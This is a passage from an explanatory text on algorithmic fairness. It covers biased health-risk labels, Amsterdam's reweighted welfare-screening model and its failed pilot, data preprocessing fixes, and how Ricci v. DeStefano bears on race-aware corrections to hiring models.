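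The study's best-known figures come from a separate simulation. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the hospital automatically put forward. The researchers swapped healthier white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it until the next pair were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. The increase measures how far the original ranking was from treating equally sick patients equally at the cut-off. A new label would not necessarily achieve as much, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year concerned, which a model can only predict.

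Doctors did little to change the share of Black patients in the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that the researchers would expect if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients with commercial insurance. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The correction did not need a different cut-off for each race, unlike some of the remedies that Chouldechova considered for COMPAS. This was a test, however, and the researchers reported only a plan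 to build the improvement into a later version.

### What we want to measure and what we record

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe this problem in general terms. They distinguish the "construct space", the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use, from the "observed space", the available measurements. A college might care about applicants' grit but have only their answers to a survey about it. In the health programme, need belongs to the construct space and cost to the observed space. Structural bias arises when the measurements distort the underlying qualities more for some groups than for others.

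Nobody can see the construct space, so any claim about bias needs an assumption about that space. Friedler and colleagues describe two. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements are close to the truth, and a fair procedure treats people alike if their records are alike. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the relevant quality, so any gap in the records is an error and a fair procedure treats the groups alike. This is the usual basis for demographic parity. Each procedure goes wrong if the other assumption is true, because the first passes on any distortion in the records and the second is unfair to whichever group has more of the quality.

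Neither assumption fits the health programme. Cost did not closely track need, and the groups were not equally healthy, since Black patients in the hospital's data had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions and white patients had 1.20. Obermeyer and colleagues instead found a measurement closer to need, a count of recorded conditions. But trusting that count requires assuming that doctors diagnose Black and white patients equally well.

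Researchers cannot confirm that assumption from the records alone. Suppose the records show diabetes in 10% of group A and 10% of group B. The true rate could be 10% in both groups, with doctors finding every case, or it could be 15% in group B, with doctors missing a third of the cases there. Both situations could produce the same records, so no statistical test on them could distinguish the two. Kusner and Loftus made the general point that many different causal stories can lead to the same dataset in a 2020 comment for *Nature*, which appears in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Researchers therefore also need experiments, expert knowledge and explicit assumptions about what they have not observed, such as access to care.

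### Later work on health labels

Testing everybody's blood is one way to check diagnoses. UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, tested volunteers when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor had seen any need. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with medical records for 186,449 participants. Among people whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of the condition. The share with no record was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia.

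Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which people without a recorded diagnosis to test. All the models used the same inputs, but some learned from recorded diagnoses and others from the blood results. When each model could pick 10% of people, those trained on diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with results in the disease range, depending on the condition. For diabetes, the entire shortfall was among non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of the undiagnosed cases in this group, and the model trained on blood results found 89%. To find that many, the latter selected 74% of undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, compared with 26% for the model trained on diagnoses, and only about 3% of those it selected had a result in the diabetic range.

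For anaemia, the records were skewed in the other direction. Doctors were 14 percentage points more likely to recognise the condition within five years in non-white participants than in white ones, and the severity of the anaemia did not explain the gap. A regulator therefore cannot assume that records always understate illness in the disadvantaged group. Checking a model against later diagnoses can also mislead. Of the anaemia models that Jeong and colleagues compared, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at finding people who already had low haemoglobin.

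Blood tests are not a perfect standard either. A single abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and Jeong and colleagues note that the diabetes test may read higher in South Asian and Black people with the same blood sugar. Similarly, *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* describes systematic racial bias in readings from pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Still, giving everyone a blood test avoids one major source of bias, doctors' decisions about whom to test.

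Developers can also compare the labels they already have. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method called AEquity and applies it to the three labels from the hospital study. With a sample of only 1,024 patients, AEquity identified chronic conditions as a less biased label than cost for high-risk patients, though differences remained among lower-risk patients. Such a method can rank the available labels but cannot show that the best one is good enough.

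The most recent change of target replaces need with predicted benefit. The sickest patients may not benefit most from extra care, although health systems assume they do. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) followed 9,266 adults in Washington State with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One cluster of clinics ranked patients by their risk of needing acute care, while another switched to ranking them by how much the programme was predicted to reduce that risk. The switch led to 92 fewer acute visits per 1,000 patient-months, with similar effects across racial and ethnic groups. The study did not assign clinics at random, so other differences between them may have contributed. Records also measure benefit less directly than illness, because they don't show what would have happened to the same patient without the programme.

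### When there is no better label, or a better label is not enough

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable". Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, add the qualification "at least in some circumstances". The hospital already held diagnoses and laboratory results that measured need more closely than its bills did, so a regulator could reasonably ask a hospital to check its label against blood tests. A court using COMPAS to predict reoffending could not make a comparable check, because nobody has a list of the crimes that the police never discovered. Employers often have only supervisors' ratings as a record of job performance, and Obermeyer and colleagues warn that racial and gender bias affects these too.

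A better label can also leave the groups with different base rates, in which case the fairness measures still conflict. It can even make a model look worse to an auditor who checks only for demographic parity. Black patients made up 11.9% of the hospital sample. From that figure and the shares in the table above, the model trained on cost put about 3.6% of Black patients and 2.9% of white patients in the top group, while the model trained on illness put in about 6.7% and 2.5%, a wider gap.

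Coots and colleagues show the same difficulty with lung cancer, where the label is the disease itself. They used a risk model to decide who should have a scan, with a cut-off of 2%, the point at which the expected benefit equals the expected cost. These are their results for four groups in a US screening trial:

| Group | Above the 2% cut-off | False negative rate | Cut-off needed for a false negative rate of about 15% |
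|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 74% | 10% | 2.3% |
| White | 62% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.3% |

To equalise the false negative rates, doctors would have to scan Hispanic people with a risk of 1.1%, who can expect more harm than good from a scan, and refuse to scan Black people with a risk of 2.2%, who can expect to benefit. Coots and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a model by its effects on patients rather than by gaps in false negative rates. Their argument is persuasive if the risk estimates are accurate for every group and 2% is the right cut-off for all of them. If the model understated the risk for Hispanic people, their high false negative rate might be the first sign of the error.

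Scans are not scarce, so giving one person a scan does not deprive another of one. But places in a care programme are limited, as are donor kidneys, and Coots and colleagues accept that officials may want some parity between groups when allocating them, even if a healthier patient sometimes goes first. They object to pursuing parity by changing how illness is measured. Some hospitals stopped adjusting for race in the equation that estimates kidney function, which made Black patients look sicker than they probably were. That could move them up the waiting list for a transplant but could also lead doctors to treat them for kidney disease they did not have.

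## Amsterdam's welfare check: training data reweighted, bias returned

The hospital in the US study could correct its tool because it had a better label than cost, but Amsterdam's welfare department had no better label than its own investigators' judgements. When its model for screening welfare applications proved biased, the city kept those labels and changed how much each training example counted, a method called reweighing. The corrected model passed its tests, but in a live pilot it was biased in the opposite direction.

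### How the city built Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted it to send fewer people to investigators and to be right more often about those it did send. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that officials also wanted to keep people out of debt, because recipients must repay any money they were not entitled to.

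In an earlier Dutch scandal over child care benefits, in which an algorithm built risk profiles, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The national government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam was unusually open about its model. It gave journalists several versions and ran their tests on its own data, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which worked with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, sets out the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) carries their account of the people involved.

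Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual features. Anyone who scored above 0.56 would go to the investigators.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the case had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label left room for subjective interpretation. The data covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate, so more than 50% of the examples were labeled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The lender's files in the first section had a similar gap, because they covered only accepted applicants.

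### The measure and the first test

The city had to decide what an unbiased model would look like. These are the figures that Lighthouse Reports gives for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
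| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. On the last, which is equivalent to predictive parity, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the last as too narrowly concerned with efficiency.

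The false positive share also has a drawback, because it depends on the base rate, the share of a group that needs investigation. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share that needs no investigation. The figures in the table imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rates would still have been 28% and 37%. Among applicants who needed no investigation, those who were not Dutch would still have been more likely to face one. It was also unclear which measure was legally preferable. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that lawyers and data scientists often cannot tell how far such statistics overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

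In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and experts re-examined the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

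The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers erred in the other direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. This may help explain the model's bias. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect Dutch applicants, the files would contain many Dutch people whose investigations had found nothing, and a model trained on those files would rate Dutch applicants as low risk. This is conjecture, but it fits the lower base rate for Dutch applicants in the table.

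### Reweighing, step by step

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) describes reweighing as a way to remove the link between group and outcome from training data without changing any label. For example, groups X and Y from the COMPAS section have 1,000 training files each and base rates of 50% and 30%.

1. Work out how common each combination of group and outcome would be if the two were independent. Each group makes up half of the files, and 800 of the 2,000 files, or 40%, have the outcome. One would therefore expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the files to belong to members of X with the outcome.
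2. Count how common the combination actually is. Here it is 500 of 2,000 files, or 25%.
3. Divide the expected share by the actual share, and give every file in that combination the result as its weight.

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

| | Files | Weight | Weighted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, outcome | 500 | 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 | 400 |
| X, no outcome | 500 | 0.30/0.25 = 1.20 | 600 |
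| Y, outcome | 300 | 0.20/0.15 = 1.33 | 400 |
| Y, no outcome | 700 | 0.30/0.35 = 0.86 | 600 |

Both weighted base rates are now 40%. During training, a mistake on a file with a weight of 1.33 counts a third more than a mistake on a file with a weight of 1. The method guarantees only that group and outcome are independent in the weighted data. Kamiran and Calders expected models trained on such data to discriminate less, and the models in their experiments did, but a model can still flag the two groups at different rates.

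Suppose the labels were accurate, so that 50% of X and 30% of Y really have the outcome. A model that learns a rate of 40% for both will give scores that are too low in X and too high in Y. The weights multiply the odds of the outcome by 0.80/1.20 = 0.67 in X and by 1.33/0.86 = 1.56 in Y. If the features reveal who belongs to which group, a member of X with a true risk of 50% will get a score of 0.40, and a member of Y with the same risk will get 0.61. The developer has made the average scores equal but has lost calibration. A single cut-off of 0.5 now corresponds to a true risk of 60% in X and 39% in Y.

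The case for reweighing is stronger if the labels are wrong. If, for example, 40% of each group actually have the outcome, but investigators were too harsh with X and too lenient with Y, the weighted base rates would be closer to the truth than the recorded ones. But reweighing reduces the influence of every positive file in X, including the correct ones, because it does not identify which labels are mistaken. Amsterdam could not tell from its files which of these situations it was in.

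Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated the first situation, with accurate labels and between 7% and 14% of people having the outcome. Reweighing brought the groups' false negative rates closer together, but partly by making the model miss more cases in the group with the higher base rate. The effect was largest when that group was a minority. Its false negative rate then rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members, and this accounted for roughly three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that figure would not notice. In medicine this harms the missed patients, but in a welfare check a missed case spares someone an investigation, and the burden shifts to the other group, whose members the reweighted model flags more often.

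### The live pilot

Amsterdam sorted its training files by Western and non-Western nationality. Among applicants whose cases had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. It did the reverse among applicants who had needed no investigation. It did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

On the earlier applications, the new model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city announced the model in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics".

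In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with possible consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, it sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at identifying cases that warranted investigation. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

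The City of Amsterdam reports in its project overview that Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by contrast, calls the model "both biased and ineffective". The disagreement about performance is hard to settle from outside because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two were not compared directly. The city also could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it re-ran parts of its analysis for the journalists.

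The city's caution about bias has some basis in the numbers. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied, the model flagged 200 of the 1,600 applicants, and half of those flags were wrong. A gap of 22% would then mean 55 wrongly flagged women and 45 wrongly flagged men. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The pilot therefore gave weak evidence that Smart Check discriminated against women and no evidence that it was fair, which the city had made a condition for continuing.

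In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The city council agreed to the decision the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Why a correction can pass a test and fail in use

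The excess of flags is the easier failure to explain. A hypothetical model might catch 60% of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flag 20% of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications need investigating, it makes 300 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. If only 7% do, it makes 42 correct flags and 186 wrong ones, with the same error rates. Smart Check learned from files in which more than half of the cases were positive, so its cut-off was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

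A fairness correction can fail for the same reason. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves which fairness criteria still hold when base rates change between training and use. It assumes that, within each group, people with the outcome still resemble earlier people with the outcome, and likewise for people without it. A model's error rates in each group then stay the same, so a model that satisfied equalized odds still does. Demographic parity and predictive parity generally stop holding. A useful model can meet demographic parity at both the old and the new base rates only if the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other.

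The false positive share that Amsterdam chose also depends on the base rate, so it can change when the base rate does. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, with false positive rates of 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for the others. If only 10% of each group needed investigating, the model would wrongly flag about a quarter of Dutch applicants and a third of the others. But in the pilot, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, so a change in base rates cannot be the whole explanation.

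Asiaee and Aryan's assumption is also doubtful in Amsterdam. The blameless people in the training files had all looked suspicious enough to investigate, so they may have differed from blameless applicants in general. Given the caseworkers' habits, they may also have differed in other ways for women than for men. Reweighting could balance the files, but it could not add the people whom nobody had investigated.

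Smart Check would probably have met a legal requirement to find and correct bias in training data before releasing a model, because Amsterdam did both. Only the results of the live pilot showed that bias had returned.

Correcting one difference can also widen another. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the gap grew after the reweighing. The city told the journalists that its analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. The gap may have grown because many of the Western applicants with positive labels were parents, so giving their files more weight taught the model to treat features common among parents as signs of trouble.

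Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model that treats migrants fairly on average may still treat migrant women unfairly, and that one that treats migrant women fairly overall may do so only in some districts. A developer can reweight every combination of characteristics, but many combinations soon have too few files. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations, or 64 once the files are also split by outcome. Amsterdam's 3,400 files would leave an average of 53 for each, and far fewer for the rare ones, where a weight based on five or six files would mostly reflect chance.

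### Other repairs to training data

Reweighing is one of several corrections that developers make to data before training. The simplest is to delete the protected characteristic, which guarantees only that the model does not use it directly. Kamiran and Calders tested this on census records. In Dutch data, they trained a model to predict who had a prestigious job, and removing sex cut the gap between the predicted rates for men and women from 35 to 18 percentage points. In a US dataset on income, the gap did not fall at all.

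They also describe "massaging", which changes labels. In the example of X and Y, the developer would relabel 100 people in X from positive to negative and 100 in Y from negative to positive, so that each group had 400 positives. The developer uses a preliminary model to choose borderline cases, where changing a label reduces accuracy the least. Relabeling makes the recorded base rates equal, but if the original labels were right, it also adds 200 errors to the data, which could conflict with a law that requires training data to be free of errors.

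Resampling reaches the same totals by duplicating some files and dropping others. The developer can choose these at random or, in "preferential sampling", choose those closest to the borderline. On the US income data, preferential sampling cut the gap between men and women from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points for one type of model, while accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 84.3%. The test records came from the same census as the training records, so the experiment could not show what happens when conditions change.

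A developer can also alter the features, for example by shifting each group's recorded incomes until the two distributions match. Income alone then no longer reveals the group, though income combined with other features still may. Generating synthetic examples for a group with few records guarantees enough examples, but a generator that learns from the existing files will also reproduce the mistakes in them.

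Collecting real records from elsewhere avoids that problem, but *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive care units, describes the effects of outside data as unpredictable, because a larger sample helps while differences between the sources do harm. For one hospital, adding data from any of the other sources improved overall accuracy but did not reliably improve it for every group of patients.

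Improving one kind of fairness may not improve another, either. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) applied reweighing and two forms of resampling to five credit datasets, then examined recourse, meaning what a refused applicant would have to change to get a different decision. Fairer predictions did not reliably make this burden more equal, although preferential sampling did better than the other methods. A bank could therefore approve two groups at similar rates while refused applicants in one group had to change much more than those in the other to be approved.

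### Whether the project was worth trying

Supporters of Smart Check compared it with the caseworkers it would have replaced. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it meant going back to a process the city itself had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. De Koning wanted to test for about another year. Their argument has force, because the city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process and then postponed it several times.

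The people Smart Check would have screened had opposed it from the start. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, heard the plans in late 2021 and called for an end to them the following March. It considered the use of age discriminatory, and the developers removed that feature. But the council also objected to the project as a whole. It argued that running everybody's personal data through a model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, a rate that would mean about 48 cases among the pilot's 1,600 applications. The council did not think the intrusion was justified by the city's other aim of finding honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt.

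Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, did not accept that the alternative was to trust the caseworkers. The council had always said that caseworkers discriminated too. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients with their claims, feared that officials would use the system to "hide themselves behind digital walls" when someone wanted to contest a decision. Formal safeguards may not do much to ease such fears. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on a study of benefit recipients' attitudes, in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change recipients' basic opposition.

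De Zwart objected to the purpose as well as the method. In his view, the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He argued that past behaviour does not justify suspicion of a particular applicant. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) claims more broadly that risk profiling in policing, welfare and migration has systematically led to human rights violations. The city had some sympathy with this thinking. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which the city published while testing the first model, tells developers that structural bias is "a social issue first and a technical issue second".

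Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, later ruled out using AI to evaluate applicants again. De Zwart suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model could also be biased and miss more eligible people in some groups than in others. But anyone it flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

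## The New Haven firefighters' exam: when US law allows correction by race

Amsterdam changed its training data according to applicants' nationality. A US employer that changed its training data according to race could break the law it was trying to obey. In the leading case, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which concerned a promotion exam, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, had much the same problem as a developer whose model selects too few people from one group.

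### The exam and its results

In 2003, 118 New Haven firefighters took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) describes how carefully the exams were prepared. The city paid a consulting firm $100,000 to design them. The firm interviewed officers, rode along with them on duty and gave most of them questionnaires about their work. It included extra minority firefighters at this stage so that the exams would not accidentally favour white candidates. The written test had 100 questions and counted for 60% of the score, and candidates had three months to study the source material. An oral exam counted for the other 40%, and two of the three assessors on every panel belonged to minority groups.

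White candidates still passed more often:

| Exam and group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Relative to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant: white | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | |
| Lieutenant: Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 54% |
| Lieutenant: Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 34% |
| Captain: white | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | |
| Captain: Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 59% |
| Captain: Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 59% |

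The last column gives the figures for the four-fifths rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The EEOC is the federal agency that enforces Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. All four minority pass rates were well below that threshold.

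A ratio doesn't reflect the size of the groups, and only eight Black candidates took the captain exam. If the 19 passes among Black and white candidates had been distributed at random, Black candidates would have had three or fewer about 18% of the time.

The gap was wider at the top of the list, and the city charter let managers choose only among the three highest scorers for each vacancy. For the eight open lieutenant posts, ten candidates were eligible, all of them white. For the seven captain posts, seven white and two Hispanic candidates were eligible.

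Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city's Civil Service Board held five meetings on the question. Christopher Hornick, a psychologist whose firm competed with the exam's designer, told the board that an "assessment center", where candidates act out typical job tasks, would have had less adverse impact. But he also called the exams reasonably good and suggested using the results. The board split 2 to 2, so the results never took effect. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed the exams then sued the city.

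### What a disparate impact claim has to show

The city argued that using the results could have made it liable for disparate impact. That doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither had much to do with how well people did the work. The Supreme Court held that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

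In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to win, by requiring workers to disprove an employer's business justification. Congress reversed that in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the doctrine into Title VII. A claim now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
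3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves its legitimate needs.

Both sides agreed that New Haven's pass rates were enough for the first step. A Black candidate who sued would have won only if the city had failed at the second step or the candidate had shown a better alternative at the third.

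### Liability in both directions

New Haven risked a disparate impact claim if it used the results, and a disparate treatment claim from the people who had passed if it discarded them. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the city had committed disparate treatment by rejecting the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white", and that a good motive did not change this.

The majority held that an employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" to believe that it would otherwise be liable. It rejected the firefighters' argument that such action is never allowed, because Congress had prohibited both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, and the Court had to give effect to both prohibitions. It also rejected the city's argument that good faith is enough, since employers might then throw out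 lawful exams at the first sign of a disparity.

The pass rates did not provide that basis, because they established only the first step. The consultants' preparation showed that the exams were job-related. The city proposed three alternatives, and the Court rejected them all:

- **Different weights.** If the oral exam had counted for 70% of the score, managers could have considered three Black candidates for the open posts. But nobody had shown that these weights would identify good officers equally well.
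- **Rounding.** The city could have rounded scores to whole numbers and treated equal scores as ties, which would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. Doing so after seeing the results, in order to raise minority scores, would have been illegal.
- **Assessment centers.** Hornick's brief remarks did not prove that the city could have used one in 2003.

The objection to rounding is based on another part of the 1991 Act, which forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race. The Court reasoned that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it may not take the larger step of discarding the test for the same reason.

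The majority also said how New Haven could defend itself if it used the results and a Black candidate sued for disparate impact. The city could answer that it had a strong basis in evidence to expect liability for disparate treatment if it discarded the results. This defence helps a city that already has a Supreme Court judgment to rely on. Another employer has to predict, before any court has examined its test, whether the evidence against the test is strong enough.

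The justices disagreed about how much evidence to require and about the city's real motive. According to Justice Alito's concurring opinion, the four dissenters would have required only "good cause" for the decision. Alito thought a jury could have found that the fear of a lawsuit was a pretext for pleasing a political ally of the mayor. An aide to the mayor had written to other officials that they should appear to reach their position by deliberation.

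### Where legal doctrine and fairness measures part

The four-fifths rule resembles demographic parity with some tolerance. In the lender's table from the first section, the model approves 84% of group A and 60% of group B. The second rate is 71% of the first, so the model would fail the rule. The result depends on whether the auditor compares pass rates or failure rates. If 95% of one group and 80% of another pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 84%, which satisfies the rule, although people in the second group are four times as likely to fail.

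Any gap in selection rates violates the fairness criterion of demographic parity, but under US law such a gap only starts a disparate impact case. An employer may keep a test that produces a large gap if the test is job-related and nobody can show a better one. An unequal base rate, which would force a developer to sacrifice accuracy to achieve demographic parity, can therefore be part of an employer's defence.

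The business necessity step is closer to predictive parity and calibration, because it concerns how a score relates to later performance. But a test can predict performance well for candidates overall and badly for a minority of them, and the three steps do not expressly require it to predict equally well for each group.

The reason for a decision can make it disparate treatment, although the doctrine is sometimes compared to a rule that a model must ignore group membership. In *Ricci*, the city never adjusted anyone's score by race and treated every candidate's result in the same way, but the Court objected to its reason. A model that never receives race as an input could likewise lead to liability if its developer chose the features in order to admit fewer people from one group.

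Equalized odds has no close counterpart in Title VII. An employer seldom learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job, so it usually cannot calculate the false negative rate. Even if it could, the 1991 Act would forbid the usual method of equalising error rates, which is to set a different cut-off score for each race.

### Technical remedies in order of legal risk

Changing the label or collecting more data carries the least risk. The health programme's software did not need data on anyone's race to predict illness instead of cost. Collecting extra examples from a group with few records takes race into account, but New Haven's consultants did something similar when they surveyed extra minority firefighters. The Supreme Court praised the city for ensuring "broad racial participation" in designing the test. The majority also wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may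 consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

A developer can also train several equally accurate models and choose the one with the smallest gap in results between racial groups. The developer needs data on race to compare the models, but the chosen model scores each applicant without it. If the developer does this before anyone applies, it looks like the test design the Court allowed. The difficulty is that the developer has chosen a model because of its racial results.

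Reweighing by race is riskier because each past applicant's race determines how much that person's file counts in training, even though the developer makes the change before the model is in use and every new applicant is scored by the same formula. If the labels were accurate, a court could see the resulting shift in the two groups' scores as an indirect way of adjusting scores by race. The developer would have a stronger case with evidence that the labels were wrong, because the change would then correct an error rather than compensate for a real difference.

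Separate cut-offs for each race carry the greatest legal risk. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans them in hiring and promotion, at least if a court treats the model's score as the result of an employment test. That ban does not cover lending or criminal justice, but a separate cut-off there still treats people differently because of race.

When an employer corrects its model matters as much as how. An employer that finds its model has rejected most Black applicants would be doing what New Haven did if it threw out the whole round of results for that reason. It could instead keep the results and build a better model for the next round, so that nobody loses a place they had already earned.

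### Five readings of the case

Legal scholars disagree about how far *Ricci* restricts these remedies. Barocas and Selbst, whose article on inherited prejudice appears in the first section, thought that *Ricci* could make many repairs to biased data legally risky, because those repairs require an employer to pay attention to race.

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) advised developers to build non-discrimination into a model's design from the start, because correcting its results afterwards resembles New Haven's decision. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that good design cannot prevent every bias, because the causes often lie in society rather than in the code. Developers therefore have to audit models in use, and Kim argued that the law allows them to revise a model in response. Amsterdam's pilot supports Kim's point about the need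 for audits.

Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, treated using race to make a model fairer as a form of affirmative action, and concluded that both Title VII and the Constitution could allow it. Hellman questioned the common belief that the law forbids any use of race in an algorithm, and argued that using race to decide which other features a model relies on can be lawful.

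Kim's reading fits the holding best. The majority said it was deciding only what an employer must show before intentionally discriminating to avoid a disparate impact, and it stressed the months candidates had spent studying. People do not study for software that screens their CVs, so changing it upsets fewer expectations. But the majority's reasoning went further than those facts. It treated a decision based on the racial distribution of results as a decision "because of race", so Barocas and Selbst had good reason to worry that a developer who reweights data or chooses among models may be making such a decision.

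### The search for a less discriminatory algorithm

At the third step of a claim, the worker has to identify a better practice. New Haven could not do this for its exam, but it may be easier for machine learning, because developers can often train many equally accurate models that make different mistakes. Researchers call this model multiplicity. In this invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, 90 of the 200 are qualified, and the employer tries two models:

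| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 50 | 44 |
| Selected from group B | 30 | 36 |
| Qualified people among the 80 selected | 65 | 65 |
| Selection rate of B relative to A | 60% | 82% |

The employer gets the same number of qualified people from either model, but only the second satisfies the four-fifths rule. An employer that trained only one model might never know that the other existed.

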